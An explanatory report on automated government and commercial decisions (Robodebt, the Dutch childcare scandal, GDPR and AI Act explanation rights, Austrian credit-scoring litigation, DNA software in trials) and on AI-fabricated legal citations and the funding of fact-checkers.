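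The government asserted at least A$1.763 billion of these debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied only on averaging and promised to withdraw them, but this does not establish how many of these people it had overpaid.

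The data matching had some value. Most of the 648,000 people in the later class action had debts based on averaging, but for about 202,000 the debt was ultimately based on real information, such as payslips and bank statements. A gap between tax records and reported income was often a good reason to look further, and the problems arose when nobody did.

Before Robodebt, officials picked out the largest and most suspicious discrepancies and examined each file by hand, often asking both the recipient and her employer for information. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the new scheme gave the recipient an income figure and left her to disprove it. The same evidence was needed as before, but the recipient now had to find it, and she had no power to make an old employer hand over records.

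This also changes how many people a government can profitably accuse. If an investigation costs A$400 and a real overpayment averages A$2,000, investigating is worthwhile only when the chance of a real overpayment is above 20%. But if a letter costs A$1 and silence counts as proof of a debt, the government gains by writing to everyone with a discrepancy, however weak the evidence. In credit disputes, cheap software helps consumers send more complaints than the bureaus want to investigate, whereas in Robodebt the government had the software and the recipients had to investigate.

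The cost of contesting can't be the whole reason why so few people did, though. The average debt was about A$4,070. For the claimant in the earlier example, whose challenge cost her $240 worth of time, even a one-in-ten chance of cancelling such a debt would be worth taking. The first appeal to the tribunal was free. Yet the tribunal made only about 545 decisions on whether averaging could prove a debt, roughly one for every 800 people who had one. (Others may have got their debts changed inside the department or on other grounds.)

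The letters may have made the government's error harder to notice. According to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), the class action alleged that the letters pointed out a difference in income and asked recipients to check, confirm or update their details. Recipients could easily take this as a request to correct their own mistake. To see that the mistake was the government's, they had to realise that it had assumed they earned a steady wage, and to believe that a government calculation could be that crude.

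### Tribunal wins that changed nothing

People who reached the tribunal usually did well. Between 2016 and 2022, it questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, according to Kyrou. In March 2017 one tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging was unlawful. He had ordered the department to explain its legal position and invited it to the hearing, but it didn't attend, and its written answer didn't say whether averaging was lawful.

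The department did not appeal against Carney's decision or any other adverse ruling at this first level of the tribunal. It cancelled or recalculated the debt in each case and kept using averaging for everyone else, on the ground that not every tribunal member had rejected it. It also failed to mention Carney's ruling to the tribunal in later cases. The tribunal held first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, so each new applicant had to start from the beginning. An appeal would have taken the case to the second level, which usually published its rulings. The department was advised internally in May 2018 not to appeal, because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

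Not appealing is the strategy that Galanter expected of repeat players, who can accept losing a case to keep a rule that favors them. A loss cost the department about A$4,000 on average, while a published ruling against it would have threatened A$1.763 billion. The recipient had won, so she had no reason to appeal either.

Some of the failure was neglect. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch told a later inquiry she had not read Carney's decision, and that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That would have been about 33 decisions per person a year, although the branch had other work to do.

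A court case about one person's debt eventually helped to end the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought the case in the Federal Court for a recipient named Deanna Amato. In November 2019, the week after it stopped relying solely on averaging, the government agreed to orders declaring her debt invalid. Carney had made the same legal point two years and eight months earlier.

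### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents had less chance of winning even their own cases. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), between 2004 and 2019 the tax office stopped families' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of a tiny mistake. Officials could treat a parent as a fraudster just for sending in a document late. The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It also admitted scrutinising 11,000 people more closely than others, and a parliamentary inquiry examined accusations that officials had deliberately targeted ethnic minorities.

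The repayment rule made errors expensive. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a mother, Gerda, whom the tax office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than she earned. Penalties raised the family's bill from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took her two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, although benefit debts may not have been the reason in every case.

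Parents had so much at stake that an appeal with a reasonable chance of success would have been worth almost any effort. But the inquiry concluded that the courts had offered them no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). Free lawyers would therefore have helped parents much less in the Netherlands than in Australia, where the tribunal usually accepted the argument.

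The scandal became public in 2018. The lawyer Eva González Pérez, the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws did much to expose it. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that even an innocent administrative error could set off a fraud investigation, according to the Associated Press. The government resigned the next month.

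In all three countries, most of those who forced a correction were people or organisations that could look across many cases. A lawyer with dozens of similar clients could tell that a mistake was not isolated, while a parent who had received one demand might not.

### Correcting decisions in bulk

Robodebt shows that a correction can achieve much more when it doesn't depend on each person appealing. The amounts below are in Australian dollars. Many people received both a refund and a later payment.

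| Correction | People | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunal decisions questioning averaging, 2016–2022 | 431 decisions | The debts in those cases |
| Government refunds | 381,000 | $751 million |
| Class action settlement, 2021 | About 394,000 | $112 million, including legal costs |
| New settlement, 2026 | About 125,000 registered | $475 million |

The legal costs of the 2021 class action were $8.4 million, or about $21 for each person it compensated. The law firm Gordon Legal had agreed to earn nothing if it lost and had promised to cover the other side's costs. The judge doubted that anyone would have funded the case otherwise. A case that costs very little per person can still be unaffordable if somebody has to risk the full amount upfront.

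A class action can also settle for too little when the evidence is hidden. In 2021 the judge saw little to suggest that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The government then set up a royal commission, an official inquiry with powers to demand evidence, which reported in July 2023 and made thousands of documents public. Recipients used them to argue that officials had known, or had been recklessly indifferent. Two men applied to reopen the old settlement, this time with help from a litigation funder, a company that pays for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. The resulting agreement added more than four times the compensation of the first, and a judge approved it in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The funder, Omni Bridgeway, gets $35 million of it. It had asked for $71 million and is appealing, according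 to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

The burden of proof matters for compensation too. The government identified the people it owed refunds, and by the 2021 settlement it had already paid back $707.9 million of the $751 million. People had to register for the 2026 money, and only about 125,000 did, fewer than a third of the number with averaged debts. Some may have thought a small payment wasn't worth the trouble, or wanted nothing more to do with the scheme. Registrants who had repaid something can take $1,750 without proving anything, while those who hadn't can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone who wants more must submit evidence for an individual assessment, which may bring a much larger sum.

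Individual assessment costs more to run. The administrator expects to spend about $57 million, or $455 per registered claimant, which the government pays on top of the compensation. The court projects that the fixed payments will arrive by February 2027 and the assessed ones by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported a faster timetable, with payment by the end of 2026. In September 2026 parliament passed a law to stop the payouts being counted as income when the government calculates people's benefits. The total cost to the government has passed $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

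The Dutch government, by contrast, paid €30,000 or more each to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims of the benefits scandal, despite warnings from its own officials, according to an investigation by the newspaper NRC that NL Times covered in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). These payments total at least €600 million. NRC relied on internal documents and seven people closely involved, so the 20,000 is not an official count. A flat payment spares victims from proving their losses, but mistaken payments cost more when the amount is larger. Australia can pay its $1,750 without asking for evidence partly because the amount is small, and partly because government records show who repaid a debt.

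### Reforms since Robodebt

The royal commission recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and consider creating a body to audit them. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Kyrou writes that the legislation requires the tribunal to publish decisions that reach significant legal conclusions, and requires its president to tell ministers about problems that affect many cases. The tribunal can also order an agency to attend a hearing. Kyrou thinks a tribunal with these powers would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017.

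Agencies can still decline to apply a ruling to other people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the government, examined four agencies in *Learning from merits review* (2024) and found that most had no agency-wide approach to learning from the cases they lost. In August 2024, the tribunal cast doubt on how the social services department was recalculating debts affected by income apportionment, another way of spreading wages over benefit periods. Two months later, the department announced that it would follow its own interpretation of the law instead. This time it said so publicly, which gave other recipients and their lawyers a chance to respond.

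Courts don't always catch the mistake either, even when the government has to prove its case. Rudge (2025), in *The ghost of Robodebt*, refers to 159 Australians believed to have faced criminal prosecution over unlawful debts since 2018, some of whom may have been convicted on defective evidence. Michigan's later work on unemployment fraud looks better. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency set up a fraud bureau led by a lawyer, and by December 2023 it reported charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues*, 2023). These are the agency's own figures and don't include a count of false accusations. But a conviction requires the state to present evidence about a particular person, which it did not have to do before MiDAS labelled someone a fraudster.

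Memories of Robodebt now affect programs aimed at richer targets. In November 2026, Australia's treasurer confirmed a pause in letters warning employers that they might owe money for unpaid contributions to their workers' pensions, after reports had compared the letters to Robodebt. The tax office responded that it had collected A$2.2 billion of these liabilities, according to Tse (2026), in *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations*. The report doesn't establish that AI chose the recipients or that the letters were wrong. Employers can often turn to an accountant or a trade association for help, which may help explain why the government paused the letters. The government also had reason to be cautious because it had just agreed to pay for Robodebt a second time. If the pause lasts, it may hurt workers whose employers do owe them money.

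## Legal rights to an explanation, and the cost of using them in court

Robodebt recipients had to work out for themselves that the government had averaged their income. People in the European Union can legally demand an explanation of many automated decisions, and people in Colorado and California are due to get similar rights in January 2027. But if an organisation refuses, enforcing the right can take years of litigation, even when very little money is at stake.

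### European law in December 2026

The main European rights are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) quotes in full, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may still leave such a decision to software if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

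Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation that relies on a contract or consent to justify a significant, fully automated decision must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. The article does not require an independent reviewer, so the human can be one of the organisation's own employees. Under Article 15, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

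The word "solely" used to leave a gap. A credit bureau could say it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision, while the lender could say it didn't know how the bureau calculated the score. The Court of Justice largely closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, summarises the result: producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score largely determines what a third party does and the person scored is significantly affected. The bureau, which knows how the score works, then has to explain it.

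Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect: it also covers decisions that a human makes using an AI system's output. The person affected can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the organisation using the system must answer, while the developer only has to give that organisation the information it needs. The right applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits.

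It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Under *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and the European Union did not change Article 86 when it amended the Act that summer. But the amendment postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that class these systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, and systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. If the exemption covers Article 86, as its wording suggests, the bank could keep using an old scoring program for years without having to give anyone an explanation under the Act.

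In late 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *The Digital Omnibus* (March 2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, reported that a draft by the national governments had dropped the change. The AI half of the package reached provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Two weeks later, governments were still exchanging compromise texts on the data protection half, as the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, had predicted in its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that negotiations would take at least two to three years.

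### Colorado's version

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new duties, which cover decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. A company must tell people that it uses such technology. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the technology played, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider.

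Unlike Article 22, Colorado's law applies even when a human makes the final decision, as long as software "materially influenced" it, so a landlord could not avoid the law by having an employee approve each refusal. The person who reviews a disputed decision must be trained, have the authority to change it, and consider the relevant evidence, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026). A tenant like Mary Louis could have submitted records of her 16 years of rent payments for somebody to review, but she could not have had her score corrected, because the right to correct personal data excludes scores, predictions and opinions.

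The company must provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a review takes an hour of a trained employee's time, a lender might plausibly call it unreasonable for a $300 loan but not for a mortgage. The exception may therefore remove the right mainly from people with small claims, who already have the most trouble finding a lawyer.

Only the state attorney general can enforce Colorado's AI law, so people can't hire a lawyer to enforce it themselves. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, says the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use the systems it regulates.

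The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)). The attorney general published draft rules in October and said enforcement would at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says this promise is not binding and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations.

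California's rules start on the same day. They apply only to larger or data-heavy businesses, and only when software substantially replaces human judgment. Where they apply, they are stronger, since a business must usually offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

### A €10 phone contract in three courts

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian customer, called CK in the court papers. Her attempt to learn why involved two public authorities and three courts.

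| Body | What it did |
|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Ordered the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet to explain its logic |
| Federal Administrative Court | Ruled on 23 October 2019 that the agency had broken the law |
| City of Vienna | Refused to enforce that ruling |
| Administrative Court of Vienna | Appointed an expert, and in February 2022 referred questions to the EU court |
| Court of Justice of the EU | Ruled on 27 February 2025 on what an explanation must contain |

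The last ruling, from the Court of Justice, came more than five years after she had won. It didn't give her the explanation either. The Court only interprets EU law, so the case had to go back to Vienna.

The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Federal Administrative Court found that she could not tell from this how the agency had predicted her behaviour. The agency disclosed nothing more after the ruling, yet the city decided that the agency had done enough. The next court to hear her case thought that only an expert could say what was missing. The expert listed the data about her, the formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value.

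The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated with the same rule. She would need other people's scores to check whether the agency's explanation was true. Suppose the agency says that living in a certain district lowers an applicant's score by 20 points. If two people who differ only in their district have scores 50 points apart, the explanation is wrong. The Court of Justice was more cautious about such lists, treating other people's data like trade secrets and leaving a regulator or judge to decide how much she may see.

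The phone contract would have cost CK €240 over two years. She lost less than that, since she kept the money and could presumably have bought a prepaid card. No figure has been published for the cost of her case. For comparison, when a different credit agency won in Austria's highest administrative court in June 2026, the state had to pay it €1,446.40, a standard sum for the costs of that one stage. This equals 12 years of CK's monthly payments. On these figures, she should have given up after the first letter unless she cared about the principle or feared that the same assessment would lead other companies to refuse her contracts.

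The agency had more at stake than she did, because a ruling on her score would affect how it deals with everyone it scores. In Luxembourg it had four lawyers and she had one. Three national governments and the European Commission also submitted arguments.

Anyone can start such a case with a free complaint to a data protection authority. But if the company appeals, as Dun & Bradstreet did, the customer has to go to court too or rely on the authority to defend its decision. Customers who go to court need savings, legal insurance, a lawyer interested in the principle or a campaign group. The GDPR allows non-profit organisations to act for individuals.

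The authority also has limited staff and money. The Datenschutzbehörde's *DSB Newsletter Nr. 02/25* (2025) reports 51 full-time posts and a budget of €6.1 million, falling to €5.9 million in 2026. From July 2025 the authority could not replace most of its roughly 20 trainees, although it was about to take on new work, including on AI.

A man who asked another Austrian agency about his data in April 2021 is still waiting. In 2019 a mail-order company had looked up his credit score, which it could use to decide whether customers could pay by invoice or in instalments. The data protection authority sided with him in January 2022, as did the Federal Administrative Court in November 2025. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that judgment in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that anyone had actually made an automated decision about him, and the possibility that the score had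 affected him was not enough.

This is a reasonable reading of a right that concerns decisions, but it means the customer must know how the mail-order company used his score to prove that he has a right to information. The company knows this, while he may know only that the checkout page didn't offer him an invoice.

### One ruling, many firms

Lawyers who defend these rights can fairly argue that CK's case shouldn't be measured against €240, because it settled what every credit agency in the EU has to explain. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision under which customers, as a rule, had no access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The ruling binds other national courts facing a similar issue, as the CJEU noted in its press release, so nobody else has to litigate these questions again.

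Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) had suspended another person's complaint until the judges in Luxembourg decided CK's. Within two weeks of the ruling, the country's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers, explaining to its members what the judgment meant for credit scoring. Later in the year, in a dispute about an energy contract, the authority ordered a company to explain a score within four weeks. CK had fought for years over what such an order should contain. This one, which the campaign group noyb (2025) published, requires the company to disclose the specific data used, the mathematical principles behind the score and the significance of each input.

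Another agency had denied making automated decisions, but an Austrian court ruled that calculating a score counts as an automated decision when other companies rely substantially on that score (PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*).

Later customers can rely on a published judgment from a high court instead of arguing the same point again, whereas the Robodebt tribunal's private rulings changed nothing for other recipients. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 people a year each gained €20 from better explanations, the total benefit would be €200,000 a year. That would easily justify one expensive case, but the person who has to bring it would get only €20 of the benefit.

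General rulings can also go against customers. The judgment of June 2026 applies to customers across Austria who can't show that a company used their score. A credit agency had good reason to pay for an appeal to get that judgment, which is how Galanter's repeat players behave. Even a favourable ruling changes little for a customer whose agency ignores it, since she still has to notice, complain and wait for an authority with 51 posts. The Austrian documents show that the rules improved quickly after February 2025, but not how many refused customers now receive an explanation they can use.

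### Software as evidence in a criminal trial

A defendant in a murder trial has more at stake than almost anyone else who faces an automated decision, so even an expensive check is worth making. But he can make it only if he can pay for it and the court allows it.

DNA software is the best-known example. When a sample contains DNA from several people, an analyst often cannot separate them by eye, and a program calculates

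likelihood ratio = chance of this sample if the defendant contributed ÷ chance of this sample if he did not

A likelihood ratio of a million means the sample is a million times as likely if the defendant contributed DNA to it as if he did not. The ratio depends on assumptions such as how many people's DNA is in the mixture and how often a faint trace fails to show up. In a New York murder case in 2016, one program, STRmix, linked the defendant to the sample, while its competitor TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result. The judge excluded the STRmix result.

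In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey's appeals court considered a defendant's access to the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. Prosecutors accused Corey Pickett of a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and the program linked him to DNA on items that police had recovered. His lawyers wanted to examine the code. Cybergenetics, which makes the program, offered access on the condition that the defence expert take only handwritten notes, with a $1 million penalty for mishandling the material.

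The company also argued that reading the code would be impractical. It has about 170,000 lines, and a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. At $300 an hour, that would cost $5.1 million. An expert would not read every line. If he could find the parts that mattered and read only 2% of the code at the same speed, the reading would take 340 hours and cost $102,000, which is still far more than most defendants can pay.

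The court ordered the prosecution to give the defence access to the code and to records of testing, known bugs and changes, under a protective order to guard the company's secrets. It required defendants to first show a particular need for the material. The judges considered whether expert testimony supported the request, how specific the request was and how well an order could protect the company. A defendant therefore needs an expert to get the material as well as to use it.

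Reading code can reveal things that ordinary testing misses. In 2016, a federal judge ordered New York City to disclose the code of its own DNA program. The defence expert Nathaniel Adams then found a function that dropped some data from the calculation without notifying the user.

Not all courts have followed New Jersey. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a murder conviction based on TrueAllele, although the defence had never seen the code. The court relied on published studies that had tested the program. There is a good argument for this approach, because a laboratory can run the program on mixtures of DNA from known people and count its mistakes, which may be a better way to judge its accuracy than reading thousands of lines of code. But these tests cover only the kinds of sample the testers chose, so they may not apply to a defendant whose sample is unusual.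 Staff of the company that developed TrueAllele also helped to write many of the studies.

In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey court extended its reasoning to face recognition. Police had identified a robbery suspect by running a surveillance image through a program, and the court ordered the prosecution to give the defence information about how the program worked, its error rates and the database it had searched. The software had only produced a lead for a human witness to confirm, so the ruling is not limited to programs whose results a jury hears.

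If a protective order stops an expert from sharing their findings, the next defendant has to pay another expert to look for the same fault. A public defender's office could spread the cost of one thorough review over hundreds of clients, but only if the court lets it reuse the results.

### People without lawyers

Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may ask an AI system what the law is, and then has to judge the answer alone. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little help with 92% of their civil legal problems. For many of them, an AI system is the only help available. In a sample of 1,600 complaints filed in US federal courts, a detector flagged AI-written text in about 1% of those from 2023 and about 18% of those from 2026.

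The best-known danger is an invented citation, a reference to a court decision that doesn't exist. A public database had logged more than 2,293 incidents of AI fabrication by the time Williams wrote. Through 2025, people without lawyers accounted for more than half of its entries. We can't tell whether they make the mistake more often than lawyers who use AI, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files. The database also contains only fabrications that somebody noticed. A company's lawyer will look up the cases a tenant cites, but the tenant may not know how to look up the company's.

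The error rates of AI tools are also uncertain. Williams cites studies in which general-purpose models answered 58–82% of questions about case law incorrectly, while specialised legal research products gave wrong or unsupported answers 17–33% of the time. The models in those studies are several generations old, and current ones are much more capable. The gap still matters because law firms pay for the specialised products, while a person without a lawyer usually has the general ones. New York's court system tells its judges and staff that general-purpose AI is unsuitable for legal research.

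Anyone with an internet connection can usually find out whether a cited case exists. It takes more skill to tell whether the case supports the argument, or whether a later court overruled it. Omissions are the hardest errors to find, since nothing in a document points to the decisive case it leaves out. Williams observes that finding one requires redoing the work the tool was supposed to do. An experienced lawyer may remember the missing case, but a tenant who needs the tool can't redo the research.

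Courts have mostly responded by making the person who signs a document responsible for it. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule for anyone who uses AI, including people representing themselves as well as lawyers. They must understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations", review the filing carefully and make sure that it contains no fictitious cases. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, argues that nobody has the evidence needed to understand the tool as the rule requires. The state bar association has acknowledged that no independent benchmarks are available, and legal aid programmes are told to track error rates themselves.

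Sanctions vary widely. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first case to attract wide attention, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in 2025 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. Judges often only warn people who don't have lawyers, but not always. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court found that only two of the 24 cases in a self-represented man's brief were genuine. He said he had hired an online consultant for less than 1% of what a lawyer would have cost, and hadn't known the consultant would use AI. The court ordered him to pay $10,000 towards the other side's legal fees.

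A strict rule has a reasonable purpose, because every invented case takes up the judge's and the other side's time, and the opponent may be no richer than the person who filed it. If people without lawyers faced no penalty, they would have less reason to check even whether a case exists, which is free. But a penalty can't make them capable of the harder checks, and some may respond by not filing at all. Those who stop using AI may also lose something useful, because some judges report that it has made the filings of people without lawyers better organised, though not better argued.

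Invented cases in a lawyer's brief are most dangerous when the opponent has no lawyer. When both sides have lawyers, each side checks the other's citations, and the judge benefits from work the parties have paid for. When a landlord's lawyer files an AI-written brief against a tenant who represents herself, the citations get checked only if the judge or a clerk has time.

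## Who pays for fact-checking

A lawyer who finds an invented citation in the other side's brief gains by exposing it. A reader who sees an invented statistic online rarely has enough at stake to check it, even if a million other people are reading the same post. Fact-checking organisations do this work and usually publish the results for free, so poor readers can see them as easily as rich readers can. But somebody has to pay the fact-checkers, and the funding affects which claims they check and in which countries and languages.

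### From claim to published check

FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, describes its method in *Our Process* (2025). Its staff go through transcripts of speeches, talk shows and political advertisements, looking for factual statements that may be wrong. They ask the speaker for evidence. If the evidence supports the statement, they move on. Otherwise they do their own research, using primary sources such as employment statistics and records of votes in Congress. Four people who had no part in writing the article usually review it, and one of them checks it word by word.

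Choosing claims also takes work. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) explains that fact-checkers weigh the harm a claim could do against the effort of checking it. Some claims about statistics are almost impossible to check because the government doesn't publish reliable figures. Many claims that deserve a check never get one. In the interviews for *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), one fact-checker said they first look for an existing check of the same claim.

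The time needed to check a claim varies widely. When volunteers checked claims for *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), their times fell into two clusters. Some claims, such as one about a shark swimming on a Houston freeway, needed only common sense, while others needed a detailed investigation. The volunteers often relied on their general understanding, whereas a professional looking at a claim about sales would check the year, how the figures count online purchases, and the breakdown by country.

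As a rough estimate, suppose a writer spends ten hours on a claim, four reviewers spend an hour each, and everyone's time costs $50 an hour. The check then costs $700, not counting time spent on statements that turned out to be true. For the same amount, the cheapest AI models in the VEX-Bench study could produce 700,000 misleading articles. One check can answer every article that repeats the claim, but each new claim needs another check.

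### Why it is hard to sell

Suppose a false health claim costs each of a million readers ten cents on average. The total harm is $100,000, so a $700 check that prevents 1% of it is worth making. But no reader should pay more than ten cents for the check, and each would do better to read a check that somebody else paid for. People who believe the claim have no reason to look for a check, so a subscription would mostly attract readers who already had doubts. According to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 96.4% of organisations put none of their fact-checks behind a paywall.

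The media executive Peter Erdelyi told fact-checkers at their annual conference in June that they have tended to think of their work as a public good, and that public goods have trouble securing stable funding. Jacobson (2026) reports in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* that only two or three of the 20 organisations Erdelyi had studied relied on donations alone, and that two of those were developing paid products. He suggested monitoring misinformation for insurers, writing guides for pharmacists and training clinic staff.

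Checking is easier to sell when one buyer has a lot at stake and can keep the result private. In due diligence, a company that plans to buy another pays accountants and lawyers to examine the seller's accounts and contracts. If they have a 5% chance of finding a problem that would have cost the buyer $1 million, it can reasonably pay them up to $50,000. They check the claims that matter to this buyer before it commits, and a rival bidder has to pay for its own investigation.

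Some publishers also pay for checks before publication. Their in-house fact-checkers verify every line of a story and quietly correct mistakes, according to *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022). Readers of those publications benefit, but these checks don't correct false claims they see elsewhere. For those, they depend on public fact-checkers, who can examine only a small selection of claims and often start after a claim has spread.

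Selling to businesses could keep a fact-checker open, and the income might also pay for free work. Selling to them would also give the organisation a reason to choose what to check based on its customers' interests. An insurer would pay to track a rumour that leads to expensive claims, but probably not one that mainly harms people without insurance.

### Small budgets and thin coverage

The network's survey covers 141 organisations in 71 countries, more than three quarters of its members. Asked about their finances at the end of 2025, 76% said they were either vulnerable (67.2%) or in crisis (8.8%). Being in crisis could mean trouble paying staff or closure within six months. The table compares 2025 with the year before.

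| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget under $500,000 | 71.6% | 74.5% |
| Average share of revenue from grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Average share of revenue from Meta | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |
| Cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |

Grants became the largest source of revenue mainly because Meta's share fell. The average revenue shares for 2025 add up to well over 100% across all sources, so they show the ranking of funders better than the exact proportions. The survey also can't include organisations that had already closed, which probably makes the year look better than it was.

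Despite the cuts, 62% of organisations grew their audience in 2025. A larger audience brings in little extra money when readers don't pay. Coverage of every topic in the survey also fell. The share of organisations that checked claims about climate science dropped from 75.2% to 55.5%.

Lawsuits affected 20.4% of surveyed organisations, up from 16.4% the year before. Even a weak lawsuit can seriously threaten an outlet with five employees, so a small fact-checker may be more careful about checking people who can afford to sue. The survey doesn't show who sued or whether any organisation dropped a check for this reason.

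The Reporters' Lab at Duke University counts fact-checking projects around the world, including many outside the network. Its total fell from 464 in 2024 to 437 in June 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. The total is still more than twice the 2016 figure of about 180.

Coverage is very uneven. The 437 projects work in 116 countries, so at least 77 of the 193 members of the United Nations have none. The United States had 61 at the end of 2025, while the other countries averaged about three each. The projects publish in 70 of the world's thousands of languages. A rumour that circulates only in a local language may never reach a fact-checker, although many speakers of smaller languages can read a larger one, and one big organisation can serve many places (the news agency AFP checks claims in 26 languages).

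AI tools could help with this, and more than half of the surveyed organisations use them in their work. But 48.9% named high cost as an obstacle, and 36.5% named poor support for languages other than English. Organisations with little money that work in less common languages may therefore get the least help.

### What Meta paid for

At the end of 2016, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began paying fact-checkers to rate posts. It used the ratings to label posts and show false ones to fewer people. The sums were small. Nieman Lab reported that the British charity Full Fact earned $171,800 from the programme in six months of 2019, and estimated that Facebook spent around $2 million on fact-checking in the United States that year, less than one cent per American. But of the 85 organisations that answered a question about the programme in the network's survey, 37.7% got more than half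 of their 2025 revenue from it.

FactCheck.org and RMIT FactLab, an Australian university project that joined Meta's fact-checking programme, both say that they, not Meta, chose which claims to check, but Meta set the limits. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, lists opinions and politicians' speech among the content Meta exempts from fact-checking in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026). A fact-checker with other income could still check a politician, but Meta's money paid for checking other people's posts. Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026) note in *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* that fact-checking grew out of journalism that held politicians to account, and that partnerships with platforms significantly changed the rules.

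Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end the American programme. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented this as a return to free expression. In the network's worldwide survey, the share of organisations working mostly on non-political online falsehoods fell from 31.4% in 2024 to 24.1% in 2025, while the share working mostly on political claims rose from 11% to 19%. Meta's money may have been drawing fact-checkers away from politics, but the year's political news could also explain the shift.

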